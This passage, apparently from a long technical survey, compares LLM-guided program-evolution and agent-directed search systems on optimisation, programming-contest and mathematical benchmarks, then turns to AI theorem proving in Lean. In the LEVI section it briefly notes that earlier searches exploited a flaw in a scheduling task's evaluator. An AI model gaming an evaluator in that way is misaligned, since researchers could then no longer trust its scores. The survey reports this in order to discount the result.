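The starting program can also steer a search. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) gives an example from the problem of sums and differences of sets. The supplied code looked only at whole numbers below 250, although the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers that may run into the millions. All the methods stalled at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. A run that dropped this code, added a hint about sparse sets and used a different model reached 99%. On circle packing, however, removing both the starting code and the expert hints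 did not change the best score.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) applies the method to managing a language model's working memory. It recommends starting from a program whose structure already scores well, because evolution refined the starting program and did not find very different kinds of program. Lange and colleagues got a similar result when they used ShinkaEvolve to improve existing contest programs. Its changes raised scores by about 2.3% on average but stayed close to the original algorithms.

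### Building on the best program so far

Hill climbing keeps selection without the full evolutionary machinery. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, measured how much it adds to best-of-N when both use the same number of calls. They divided each budget into *T* rounds of *N* calls, with every call in a round modifying the best program so far. Setting *T* to 1 gives best-of-N.

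On circle packing, the best division of 128 calls to an 8-billion-parameter model beat best-of-N by 0.119, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. On a problem about distances between points, the gain was 0.102 with 128 calls but only 0.016 with 512, when the scores had little room left to rise. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of hill climbing, because the researchers picked the best division after seeing the results. They still suggest that reusing a good program can help a lot when single replies fall well short of the best published result.

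Beck and colleagues tested a similar method, which they call Hill Sampling, with open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 modifications of the current program, and the best one replaces it if it scores at least as well. Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated sampling on circle packing and gave the best result on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where it improved on AlphaEvolve's 2025 bound. It had no advantage on the problem with the misleading starting code.

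The circle-packing result took 14 rounds and about 7,200 programs. It beat the previous best published sum by less than a hundred-millionth, so good methods can no longer be distinguished by their best scores on this problem. On the minimum overlap problem, Beck and colleagues tried adding archives, random or deliberately varied parents, separate subpopulations and the output of earlier programs. None improved the results significantly, and most made them worse.

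This conflicts with the ShinkaEvolve tests, in which hill climbing soon stalled. One possible reason is that ShinkaEvolve made fewer attempts per step. It generated only 150 programs in total, so a hill climb that went in a poor direction had few chances to recover, whereas Hill Sampling could make 512 attempts from each program. Beck and colleagues also weren't trying to limit the number of calls. Rules that preserve variety may be more useful when a project can generate only a few hundred programs.

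### Adding the components one at a time

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison. It tests 30 harnesses on three mathematical problems with each of four models, using more than 3.1 million model replies in total.

Their baseline is *sequential best-of-N*, another name for hill climbing in rounds. From there, they added OpenEvolve's features step by step:

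- Choosing parents from several top programs instead of only the best gave no significant gain on any combination.
- Occasionally choosing a parent at random from the whole history helped on some combinations and hurt on others.
- Making fewer modifications per round but running more rounds, then adding varied example programs and islands, gave no steady improvement.

They also tried a separate set of changes based on tree search, which scores a program partly by its best descendant. This helped mainly on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

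To rank the harnesses, the researchers estimated how often the best of a harness's five runs would beat the best of five baseline runs on at least seven of the 12 combinations. The highest figure was 91%, for a harness that modified the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. The full OpenEvolve recipe had the lowest, at 3%. The leader's advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of harnesses tested. With only five runs of each, the researchers could have missed some modest real advantages.

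Since no harness was best everywhere, the researchers tried choosing one during the search. They used the recorded runs to simulate starting 12 harnesses and dropping the weakest as scores came in. Five remained after a quarter of a full run, two after half and one after three-quarters. Together, these partial runs add up to five full runs, because (12 + 5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5.

This raised the average score from 84.35% for five baseline runs to 85.75%. Five randomly chosen harnesses, all run to the end, averaged 84.54%, so most of the gain came from dropping weak runs early. The Heilbronn problem accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over the baseline, though one of the four models did worse on it.

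The models in this study were small by the standards of 2026, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest had only 160 calls per run. A stronger model might make better use of several example programs in one prompt. It might also need less help from the harness because it can make larger improvements in one reply. The study cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Width and depth

A project also has to divide its budget between more runs and longer runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) call the number of independent runs *width* (*k*) and the number of iterations in each run *depth* (*t*). The budget is *k* × *t* proposals, and the result is the best score from any run. They ran each of three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, always using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. From the records of these runs, they calculated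 the expected best score for every smaller width and depth.

The systems were OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. EvoX revises its own search strategy as it runs, and AdaEvolve adjusts how widely it explores. One task, Cloudcast, is to plan cheap data transfers between cloud regions. The table shows expected scores at full depth, multiplied by 1,000 for Cloudcast and by 100 for Heilbronn. Higher scores are better.

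| System | Cloudcast, 1 run | Cloudcast, 40 runs | Heilbronn, 1 run | Heilbronn, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX comes last with one run and first with 40. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve leads with one run, but EvoX overtakes it with 40.

Rankings can reverse like this when one system is less reliable but occasionally does much better. Suppose system A always scores 10, while system B scores 15 in one run out of ten and 5 in the others. B averages 6 per run, but more than 98% of the time its best score in 40 runs is 15.

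The best way to split a budget between runs and iterations also varied. On a task about serving language models, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Adding iterations to a run often stopped helping well before the 200th, after which starting a new run was a better use of the calls.

These results weaken any ranking based on one run per system, including the single ShinkaEvolve runs in the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues. They also show that part of a search method's apparent advantage can come from making more attempts. A record can come from 4 successes in 140 runs, as with FunSearch, or from a single lucky run, and these lead to very different expectations for the next project.

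### Ten records for $28

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reports ten new circle-packing records, found on a home computer for $27.72 in model costs. The system keeps one current program, with no population or islands, and prompts Claude Fable 5.1 for a complete replacement at each iteration. The records are for between 101 and 114 circles, with sums of radii 2.4% to 5.4% above the old ones. Packomania, the website that keeps these records, accepted them.

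The starting program beat all ten old records before the first paid model call. It was a fairly simple optimiser that tried many random arrangements of circles and then calculated the best radii. The model calls then raised the total score across 12 targets by about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98, with nearly all of the gain in the first five calls. The system set no record for 26 or 32 circles, which many groups have studied. The old records for the larger numbers were evidently weak enough that anyone with a reasonable optimiser could have broken them.

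### Evidence for the evolutionary components

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) is the strongest recent defence of elaborate search. The system first prompts a model for several deliberately different programs and keeps even weak ones if their structure is unusual. Its archive is a form of MAP-Elites that can sort programs by features such as the number of loops or by their scores on particular tests. A small model makes about 90% of the changes. LEVI occasionally gives a larger model good programs of different kinds and prompts it to propose one that belongs to none of those kinds.

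LEVI had the best score on six of seven problems in computer systems research, at 3.3 to 6.7 times lower cost than published runs of other evolutionary systems. The published runs used stronger models for most of their calls. Tanveer also ran LEVI and its rivals with the same model and budget, and on one scheduling task LEVI passed every rival's final score within about 50 evaluations. That task's evaluator has a flaw that other searches have exploited, so this result is weaker evidence than those on the other problems. The main cost comparison is with other elaborate systems, so it is little evidence of whether a well-run hill climb would have done as well.

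Chip design allows a more direct comparison with sampling. In *CoEvoP&R* (2026), language models write the objectives that guide where components are placed on a chip, and the most faithful evaluation requires routing all the wires. With 24 of these evaluations each, one-shot sampling scored 2.14, while an evolutionary version that used only scores reached 3.42. Removing records of past failures from the full system also worsened its results.

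The evidence is stronger for keeping good programs and building on them than for using islands or any particular rule for variety. These extra components look most promising when researchers can run only a few evaluations and have to learn as much as possible from each one.

### Short lineages and the substitution argument

Repeated sampling works when a single reply can contain the whole solution. Such a solution does not need a long chain of reasoning, so selection cannot be replacing one. The successes of independent sampling in the nine-problem comparison are therefore little evidence about whether selection could replace months of work in which each step depends on earlier ones.

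Even evolutionary runs usually reach their results in a few steps. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with 100 iterations each. The median lineage depth of the best program was 6 on mathematical problems and 4 on programming contests, and lineages this short require little long-horizon coherence.

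Much of the remaining effort was repetition or fine-tuning. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose over time in nearly every run. The database kept the programs but apparently not the reasons for removing parts of them.

The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings with a standard optimiser, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score from the whole evolutionary run, so tuning a good structure that the search had already found could usually replace the rest of the run.

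Short lineages do not prove that selection would fail on longer chains. Most of these benchmarks may not require longer chains, partly because people have already chosen a good representation, written a graded evaluator and supplied a working program. Gideoni and colleagues' change to the formulation of the uncertainty inequality was research that none of the searches could have done, because each had to work within the formulation it was given.

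A better test of whether search can substitute for sustained reasoning would start from a problem that repeated sampling fails to solve even with a large budget, and use a formulation that nobody had improved with the solution in mind. If a search then succeeded through dozens of dependent changes, selection would have produced a result that otherwise requires long-horizon coherence. AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm, which took 15 changes, comes closer to meeting this test than most of the benchmark results, although its researchers also chose the search space and the measure of progress.

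## Search directed by long-running agents

In FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the systems modelled on them, a fixed harness runs the search and the model only proposes candidates. During 2026, several groups instead let a *coding agent* run the search. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code over many steps and chooses its own next action. It decides what to read, tests ideas before submitting them, and judges when a candidate is ready. The evaluator stays the same, so researchers can compare short model calls with more sustained work on the same scored tasks.

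Farahbakhsh and colleagues, who built AgentDiscover, argue that designers who fix a search rule in advance are betting that they understand the problem better than the model will. With a fixed rule, a stronger model can improve only the candidates, while an agent can also improve the search itself. The earlier finding that no fixed harness is best on every problem gives this argument some support. But an agent can lose direction over a long run, so these systems need ways to prevent this.

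*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system, uses shared files for this. Each agent works in its own folder and can read three shared collections: scored attempts, notes on what the agents have learned, and "skills", which are reusable procedures and scripts. A *heartbeat* interrupts each agent with reminders to write a note after every submission, to organise the notes after every ten, and to try a fundamentally different approach after five submissions without improvement. Several agents can run at once, and they influence one another only through the shared files.

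One of CORAL's tests was a programming exercise that Anthropic created for job applicants. The task is to make a program that starts at 147,734 cycles on a simulated processor run in as few cycles as possible. With Claude Opus 4.6, one CORAL agent reached 1,350 cycles after 56 submissions, while OpenEvolve reached 2,740 after 363. Four CORAL agents working together reached 1,103 after 596 submissions.

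Comparing systems by number of submissions favors the agents. On this task, a CORAL agent ran its program privately before 57% of its submissions, so it could fix a crash without using up an evaluation. OpenEvolve has to use an evaluation to discover the same crash. Comparing systems at equal spending on model calls is fairer, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues did this for many of their tests.

### How AgentDiscover works

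AgentDiscover divides a search into sessions, each run by a fresh agent:

1. The agent starts in a folder with a description of the problem, a summary of past results, a target score, and any tools and advice that earlier sessions left.
2. It queries a database of past attempts, plans, and runs its own experiments.
3. It submits a program, naming the idea behind it and the earlier programs it builds on, and predicts the score.
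4. A server scores the program where the agent cannot reach the evaluator, then returns the result with a *steering message*.
5. The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has stalled, its context has become too expensive, or it reaches the session's limit. It then writes a lesson for later sessions and stops.

The steering message gives the predicted and actual scores, the distance to the target, and the number of submissions left. From the fifth submission on, it can also include a warning that a new session would probably cost less than continuing. The message arrives as the normal reply to a submission, so it does not interrupt the agent. CORAL's heartbeat, by contrast, stops and restarts the agent, which wasted about 10% of CORAL's model calls in tests by Farahbakhsh and colleagues.

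The database is a *graph database*, which stores items and the links between them. The items include programs, ideas, sessions and lessons. Links record which idea a program uses and which programs it came from. A single query can then express a selection rule from an older search method. For example, a query for the best program under each idea selects roughly the same programs as MAP-Elites would.

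The agents wrote more than 2,500 queries across all runs. The most common query listed each idea with the number of times agents had tried it and its best score. On Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, every leading program used a variant of one kind of network, so an agent looked up the best result from any other approach. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a saved query found kinds of algorithm that several sessions had recommended but none had tried. A fixed selection rule could not have found these, because it does not use the lessons.

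An optional second agent, the *meta agent*, writes advice between sessions. It sees transcripts and scores but not the candidate programs or the evaluator. Its advice covers which ways of working were effective, and it is instructed to leave the choice of what to try next to the search agent.

### Results at equal spending

Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran five systems on Anthropic's processor task, all with Claude Opus 5 and the same evaluator. The table gives the lowest number of cycles each system reached. The last column comes from a second run with a budget of $118.

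| System | First run, $25 | First run, $100 | Second run, $118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 960 | 1,010 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,098 | 1,139 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,148 | 1,151 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,174 | 1,190 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,187 | 1,652 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any other system did with its full budget. But EvoX, in which the model only proposes candidates, beat the agent-directed CORAL in both runs, so putting an agent in charge does not guarantee a better search.

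OpenEvolve also came much closer to CORAL with Opus 5 than with Opus 4.6. Its result fell from 2,740 cycles to 1,174, while CORAL's result with one agent fell only from 1,350 to 1,148. The budgets and settings differed between the two studies, but the stronger model probably accounts for much of the change. The fixed loop allows only one reply at a time, and this limit matters less when a reply can contain more of the necessary changes.

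AgentDiscover's programs would have placed first among the original competitors in seven past contests on AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site. The researchers compared it with three other systems on five of these contests, at equal spending. CORAL would have won three of the five, OpenEvolve one and EvoX none. When the rankings included programs people submitted after the contests ended, AgentDiscover came first in two of the five, third in two and fifth in one. The models may have seen published solutions to these old contests in training, but all the systems in the comparison used the same model.

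The *first autocorrelation inequality* is one of the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. In a single run with a $100 budget, AgentDiscover lowered the bound to 1.50274, compared with 1.5053 in AlphaEvolve's first results. CORAL reached 1.50282 with the same model and budget. Both systems could search the web on this problem, so they could have built on published solutions.

On eleven further tasks, AgentDiscover had the best score on seven and tied for best on four. These comparisons are weaker because they limited the number of submissions rather than spending. Most also compared a single AgentDiscover run with the published average of four runs of each other system.

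The overall result is unlikely to be due to luck. Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeated nine tasks two or three times, and AgentDiscover had the best average on all of them. On five of them, its worst run beat the best result of every other system. They did not repeat the autocorrelation problems, and no independent group has yet published a comparison.

### What happens when an agent loses its context

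Each switch to a fresh agent is a *context reset*, and only the stored records carry over. Resets seem to help in AgentDiscover, though they should hurt if long projects required one unbroken train of thought. When a search had gone more than five submissions without an improvement, the next improvement was more likely, and larger on average, if a reset came first. In one Cloudcast run, every improvement came right after a reset.

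This comparison was not randomised. The agents often decided for themselves when to stop, so the stalls that ended in a reset may have differed from the others. A reset also both removes the old reasoning and makes the new agent review the project. In eight sessions the researchers examined, the period before the first submission accounted for a quarter of the model calls but two-thirds of the searches through past work. An old agent that had to review the records as thoroughly might have improved too.

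The test of the meta agent was better controlled. The researchers ran a task about scheduling database transactions five times. They copied each run at three points, which gave 15 pairs that started from identical records. In one copy in each pair, the next agent received advice from the meta agent.

| Outcome | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the previous best within two submissions | 73% | 33% |
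| Beat the previous best within ten submissions | 87% | 53% |
| Median score of all submissions | 0.832 | 0.801 |

After two more sessions, the advised search was ahead in ten pairs, level in two and behind in three. If advice made no difference and the pairs were independent, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would happen about 9% of the time. The pairs came from only five runs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The meta agent used Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the Claude Haiku 4.5 that ran the search. Some of the benefit may have come from Opus's general knowledge rather than from reading the transcripts.

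The resets may work because the records preserve coherence, or because these tasks need little of it. Resetting agents with an empty database would help to answer this, but the researchers did not report such a test. CORAL includes a partial substitute, in which Qu and colleagues prevented a single agent from writing notes and skills. Its result on the processor task worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles, and results on two other difficult tasks worsened by about 3% to 4%.

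The agents' notes record why changes worked or failed, which a list of programs and scores would not. One note from the processor task explains why moving an operation to a less busy part of the processor saved six cycles, and why the same move failed one level further down the tree. On another task, the agents kept a folder of approaches that had never worked. But they wrote notes or skills mainly on the hardest tasks, where they wrote more than one for every two attempts, compared with about one for every twenty on ordinary benchmark tasks. On most of these benchmarks, agents apparently don't need to remember much about why earlier attempts failed.

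Even without notes, the CORAL agent reached 1,601 cycles, far better than OpenEvolve's 2,740. By that measure, about four-fifths of its advantage came from something other than the notes, most likely work within a session. In AgentDiscover, too, a fresh agent does a lot of work before its first submission. In the eight sessions, it made 28 model calls on average and read 2.8 million tokens in total, counting text each time it was re-read.

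The records and the target therefore provide continuity between sessions, but the agent still has to stay coherent within each one. These results are good evidence that a search doesn't need a single unbroken context, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need agents able to work steadily for an hour or more.

The graph database may matter less than keeping good records in some form. When the researchers replayed the eight sessions with the same history in ordinary files, the agents needed 1.4 times as many model calls before their first submission. The researchers did not measure whether the final programs were any worse.

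Sharing records between agents has given mixed results. In CORAL, four agents working together beat the best of four separate agents on all three tasks tested. On the processor task, two-thirds of the new best scores came from modifying another agent's program. In AgentDiscover, four agents found good solutions to the scheduling task sooner than one agent, but did no better than one agent for the same money.

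### Testing explicit hypotheses

An agent might also stay on course by following the steps of the scientific method, as the system in *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) requires. In each iteration, the agent states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes the code, tests it, and explains any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalls, a second agent works without the project's history and receives a prompt that challenges a basic assumption.

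The task was to write a program that finds *motifs*, short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. The score measures how well the motifs separate real binding sites from decoys, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The resulting program averaged 0.842 on 132 datasets and ran 11 times as fast as STREME, a widely used tool that averaged 0.803.

This project may have generated about as much text as FunSearch did for one of its cap set problems. Smith presents the project as more efficient because it made roughly 2,100 model calls, while FunSearch generated two million programs for that problem. The counts do not support that conclusion, because each of Smith's calls was a whole agent session, which averaged 106,000 tokens and could include many model calls as this report uses the term. The project used 229 million tokens altogether. Spread over two million programs, that would be about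 115 tokens each, roughly the length of a short function.

The goals were different too. Smith's system had to outperform an existing tool, while FunSearch had to complete an exact mathematical object and used most of its calls on the last few vectors. The models were also years apart. Smith's project cost a few hundred dollars and FunSearch an estimated $800 to $1,400, a far smaller difference than the one between 2,100 and two million.

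Smith's later experiment is much more informative. It compared ten versions of the system, most with some of the scientific steps removed. Smith ran each version ten times, with 15 scored iterations per run, and compared the results with the best of 15 independent attempts. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent attempts made with a prompt that left out the scientific steps.

The full scientific method did worst, averaging 0.794 after 15 iterations, while the best of 15 independent attempts had an expected score of about 0.846. The full method also used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with 15 million for the independent attempts. The best version averaged 0.890 with 6.9 million tokens. Its prompt contained only the problem, instructions for using the evaluator, a starting program and the last attempt.

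Completing the forms did not make the agents better at judging their own ideas, which helps explain why the extra steps were of so little use. Across the versions that required predictions, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and the predictions did not improve during a run.

The minimal version's advantage disappeared on a separate test with real genomic data. Its best program scored 0.874, the best independent attempt 0.876, and the best program from the full method 0.877. Smith concludes that automated research amounts to "sampling, selection, and remixing" of what a model learned in training. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one model, one well-studied problem and runs of 15 iterations. The results show that a prescribed form of reasoning can cost a lot without improving a search. CORAL's notes may have been more useful because the processor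 task was harder and produced more findings worth keeping.

### Improving a program in five edits

In *OptiArena*, Peng and Wang (2026) studied what models can do with very few steps. They gave each of 12 models a game-playing program and allowed five edits. The five games included Othello, Hex and Connect 4. After each edit, an evaluator returned the results of a few trial games. The models had no other tools, and their programs had a fixed time limit for each move.

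The models started from a deliberately weak program in one condition and a competent one in the other. They improved the weak programs more consistently, partly because a weak program has more room for improvement. But a search for new results spends most of its time trying to improve a program that is already good without breaking it, so success at the start of a search is a poor guide to how well a few short calls will do later. The main results use one run for each combination of model, game and condition, so small differences between models mean little.

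### Updating the model during the search

Two other systems train the model itself on the problem while the search runs, instead of keeping lessons in files and databases. Each reply is still a separate short attempt, but later replies come from a model updated using the scores of earlier ones.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025) combines a large program database with reinforcement learning on small open models. In tests with two models on four problems, the search consistently got better results when the model was trained during it. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they had not been trained on, so they had apparently learned something general about improving programs.

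Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, developed a related method called TTT-Discover. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A run has 50 steps, and in each step the system does the following:

1. It chooses eight starting solutions from those found so far.
2. The model writes 64 replies for each starting solution, or 512 in total.
3. The evaluator scores the resulting solutions.
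4. The system adjusts a small set of added weights in the model, so that replies like the best ones become more likely.

A complete run produces 25,600 replies and costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a search for a record needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

*J* = log E[e^(β*R*)]

where *R* is the score of a reply, E is the average over replies from the same starting solution, and β controls how strongly the best replies dominate. Suppose 63 replies score 1.0, one scores 1.5, and β is 10. The best reply then counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as each of the others, which gives it 70% of the total weight. The system adjusts β for each starting solution, because a value that is too high early on makes training unstable, and one that is too low later barely rewards small improvements.

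To choose starting solutions, the system gives each one the value

*Q* + *cP*√(1 + *T*) / (1 + *n*)

For a given solution, *Q* is the best score of any solution made from it, or its own score if the system has not used it yet. *P* is larger for solutions that rank higher. *T* is the total number of times the system has chosen a starting solution, *n* is the number of times it has chosen this one or its descendants, and *c* sets the weight given to exploration. The system can therefore choose a rarely used solution over a slightly better one.

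Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a program that runs one of the central computations in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system. The aim was to make the program as fast as possible on a graphics chip. Every version of the method had the same number of replies. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

| Version | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
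| Full method | 1,203 |
| Reuse of earlier solutions, training on the average score | 1,986 |
| Reuse of earlier solutions, no training | 2,061 |
| Full training method, no reuse | 5,274 |
| Independent attempts | 5,352 |

Training barely helped when every attempt started from scratch. Reusing earlier solutions cut the time by more than half, and training with the new objective then cut it by another 42%. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences are large. Even a model that learns as it searches seems to need selection to carry progress from one reply to the next.

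AgentDiscover later beat TTT-Discover on every task that allowed a direct comparison. Its program for the same AlphaFold computation took 2,080 microseconds on an older type of graphics chip, compared with 2,198 for TTT-Discover's, and the search cost only $10. But AgentDiscover used GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model, so these results do not show that keeping records works better than training. TTT-Discover also needs a graded score, and its developers name problems with only pass-or-fail results as the most important direction for future work.

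### A sequence of records on three problems

All these systems have worked on the same few mathematical problems, so readers can follow the records from one method to the next. In the first autocorrelation inequality, the aim is to find a non-negative function on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 whose convolution with itself has the lowest possible peak relative to the square of the area under the function. A constant function gives a ratio of 2, and every such function provides an upper bound on the minimum. The second inequality is the convolution problem described earlier.

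Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size, *A* and *B*, so that the most common difference between a number in *A* and a number in *B* occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce each difference only once (counting 1 and −1 as different). The bound concerns the ratio of the most common difference's count to *n* as *n* grows.

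| Method | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | Erdős overlap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records before AlphaEvolve | 1.50973 | 0.8892 | 0.38093 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 1.50530 | 0.8962 | 0.38092 |
| AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 | 0.38092 |
| ThetaEvolve, 2025 | 1.50314 | 0.9468 | not reported |
| TTT-Discover, January 2026 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 | 0.38088 |
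| CORAL, 2026 | 1.50282 | 0.9576 | 0.38089 |
| AgentDiscover, October 2026 | 1.50274 | 0.9628 | 0.38077 |

These results are not a fair ranking of the methods, because the models, budgets and starting points differ. ThetaEvolve reached 1.50314 by improving AlphaEvolve's published function, but only 1.50681 from scratch. TTT-Discover started from scratch, and a version with a model about as small as ThetaEvolve's reached 1.50525. More than four-fifths of the improvement from AlphaEvolve's first result to AgentDiscover's came from a later AlphaEvolve run.

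TTT-Discover's search on the first inequality shows that a series of short attempts can pass through several stages. Early replies used gradient methods and lowered the bound to about 1.510. Later ones mostly used linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, and reached about 1.504. The final gains came from concentrating on the few constraints that limited further progress. Nobody suggested these changes during the run, although the linear programming drew on published mathematical work.

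On the overlap problem, 25,600 independent replies from gpt-oss-120b gave an upper bound of 0.38091, which beat AlphaEvolve's. Mathematicians have proved that the true value is above 0.379005, so the improvements in the table have together closed only about 8% of the gap between the earlier upper bound and that limit. Later work on training during the search, such as *CURIO* (2026), still includes all three problems among its tests.

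## Proofs, which can be checked exactly but give no partial score

Every search described so far could compare two imperfect candidates by their scores. Unfinished proofs have no such scores, which is why FunSearch's developers excluded theorem proving. Yet between September and November 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open statements in mathematics, without using evolutionary search as far as their developers have disclosed.

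### An exact checker without a scale

Lean checks a proof with a small trusted program, the *kernel*, which tests every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however the author found the proof. Checking an ordinary proof takes seconds or minutes, so Lean is a fast evaluator for mathematics, with a much stronger guarantee than a simulator or a benchmark.

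But the result is only pass or fail. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue with the rest of the file, but the file is incomplete whether "sorry" replaces the entire proof or a single inequality in a thousand lines. Counting the gaps would not measure progress, because anyone can split a theorem P into two lemmas, "Q" and "if Q, then P". If Q only restates P, the second lemma is easy, and half the lemmas are proved without any progress.

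Without partial scores, hill climbing has no way to rank failed attempts. The search gets no signal until the proof is complete, and the number of calls needed grows exponentially with the proof's length. Repeated sampling still works when a single attempt has a reasonable chance of success. If one attempt in a thousand produces a complete proof, 3,000 independent attempts will include at least one about 95% of the time, and the kernel will separate it from the failures. Sampling alone is not enough for theorems that no single attempt can prove.

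### Signals before the proof is complete

When a step in a proof fails, Lean's error message shows where it failed, which facts are available there and what remains to prove. A model can use this information to repair the step. But the number of errors is a poor measure of progress, because the only remaining error may be at the step where the whole approach fails.

Splitting a proof into lemmas preserves progress, because a lemma that the kernel has accepted stays proved even if other parts of the proof fail. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean this way. The system proved all seven target theorems, using 258 lemmas and theorems and about 27,000 lines of code. The papers already contained the arguments, so the system had a plan to follow, as did the model calls that solved the Towers of Hanoi. On an open problem, someone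 has to guess which lemmas will be useful, and the kernel can confirm only that they are true.

Some systems learn to estimate progress. Google's AlphaProof trains a neural network to predict how much work an unfinished proof still needs, and uses the prediction to decide which steps to try. Since the network learns from earlier proofs, its estimates are probably least reliable when a problem needs an unfamiliar idea.

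A model can also grade an argument written in ordinary mathematical prose. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked to try, but had found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic's record of one agent's work leaves out the model's private reasoning, but shows that the agent kept its visible thinking in files of notes and draft proofs, and that other Claude agents acted as referees. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the result, and Claude and another member of staff formalised it in Lean. Unlike Lean's kernel, a model acting as referee can judge a partial argument, but it may also accept a wrong one.

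Mathematicians can sometimes turn a theorem into a search for a finite object, as they did with the lower bounds for cap sets. In Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, AlphaEvolve searched for *gadgets*, finite structures that complexity theorists use to show that one problem is at least as hard as another. Better gadgets gave new theorems about dividing a network into *k* groups with as many links as possible between them. AlphaEvolve could score each gadget because existing theory supplied the rest of the proof.

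### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work in unusual detail. On 1 September, the company's staff started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents used an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Staff asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others to prove that they can break down.

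Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier related problem in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without any outside force. Staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and shared them with the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents completed the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

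Lean therefore seems to have been useful mainly at the end. Before that, the agents and the staff had to judge which ideas were worth keeping. The Euler result provided the intermediate signal that an unfinished proof lacks, but only because people had included the easier problem and redirected the work when the agents solved it. Passing insights between groups resembles the exchange between islands in an evolutionary search, except that the insights were selected by judgment instead of a score.

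The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

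If 10,000 agents produced all 130 billion tokens, each wrote about 13 million on average, roughly as much text as a hundred novels, whereas a FunSearch call produced one short function. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore a success for a large team of long-running agents and offers little support for replacing sustained reasoning with short calls. OpenAI does not say how much of the argument any one agent developed, so it is unclear how long a single agent had to stay coherent.

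The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on the Euler equations with Anthropic's models for about a year before reaching a related result. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the equations can break down. Their version allowed an outside force, so the two results differ. OpenAI also had a newer model and began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The difference between a year and 50 hours is therefore not a fair measure of what parallel agents add.

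### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

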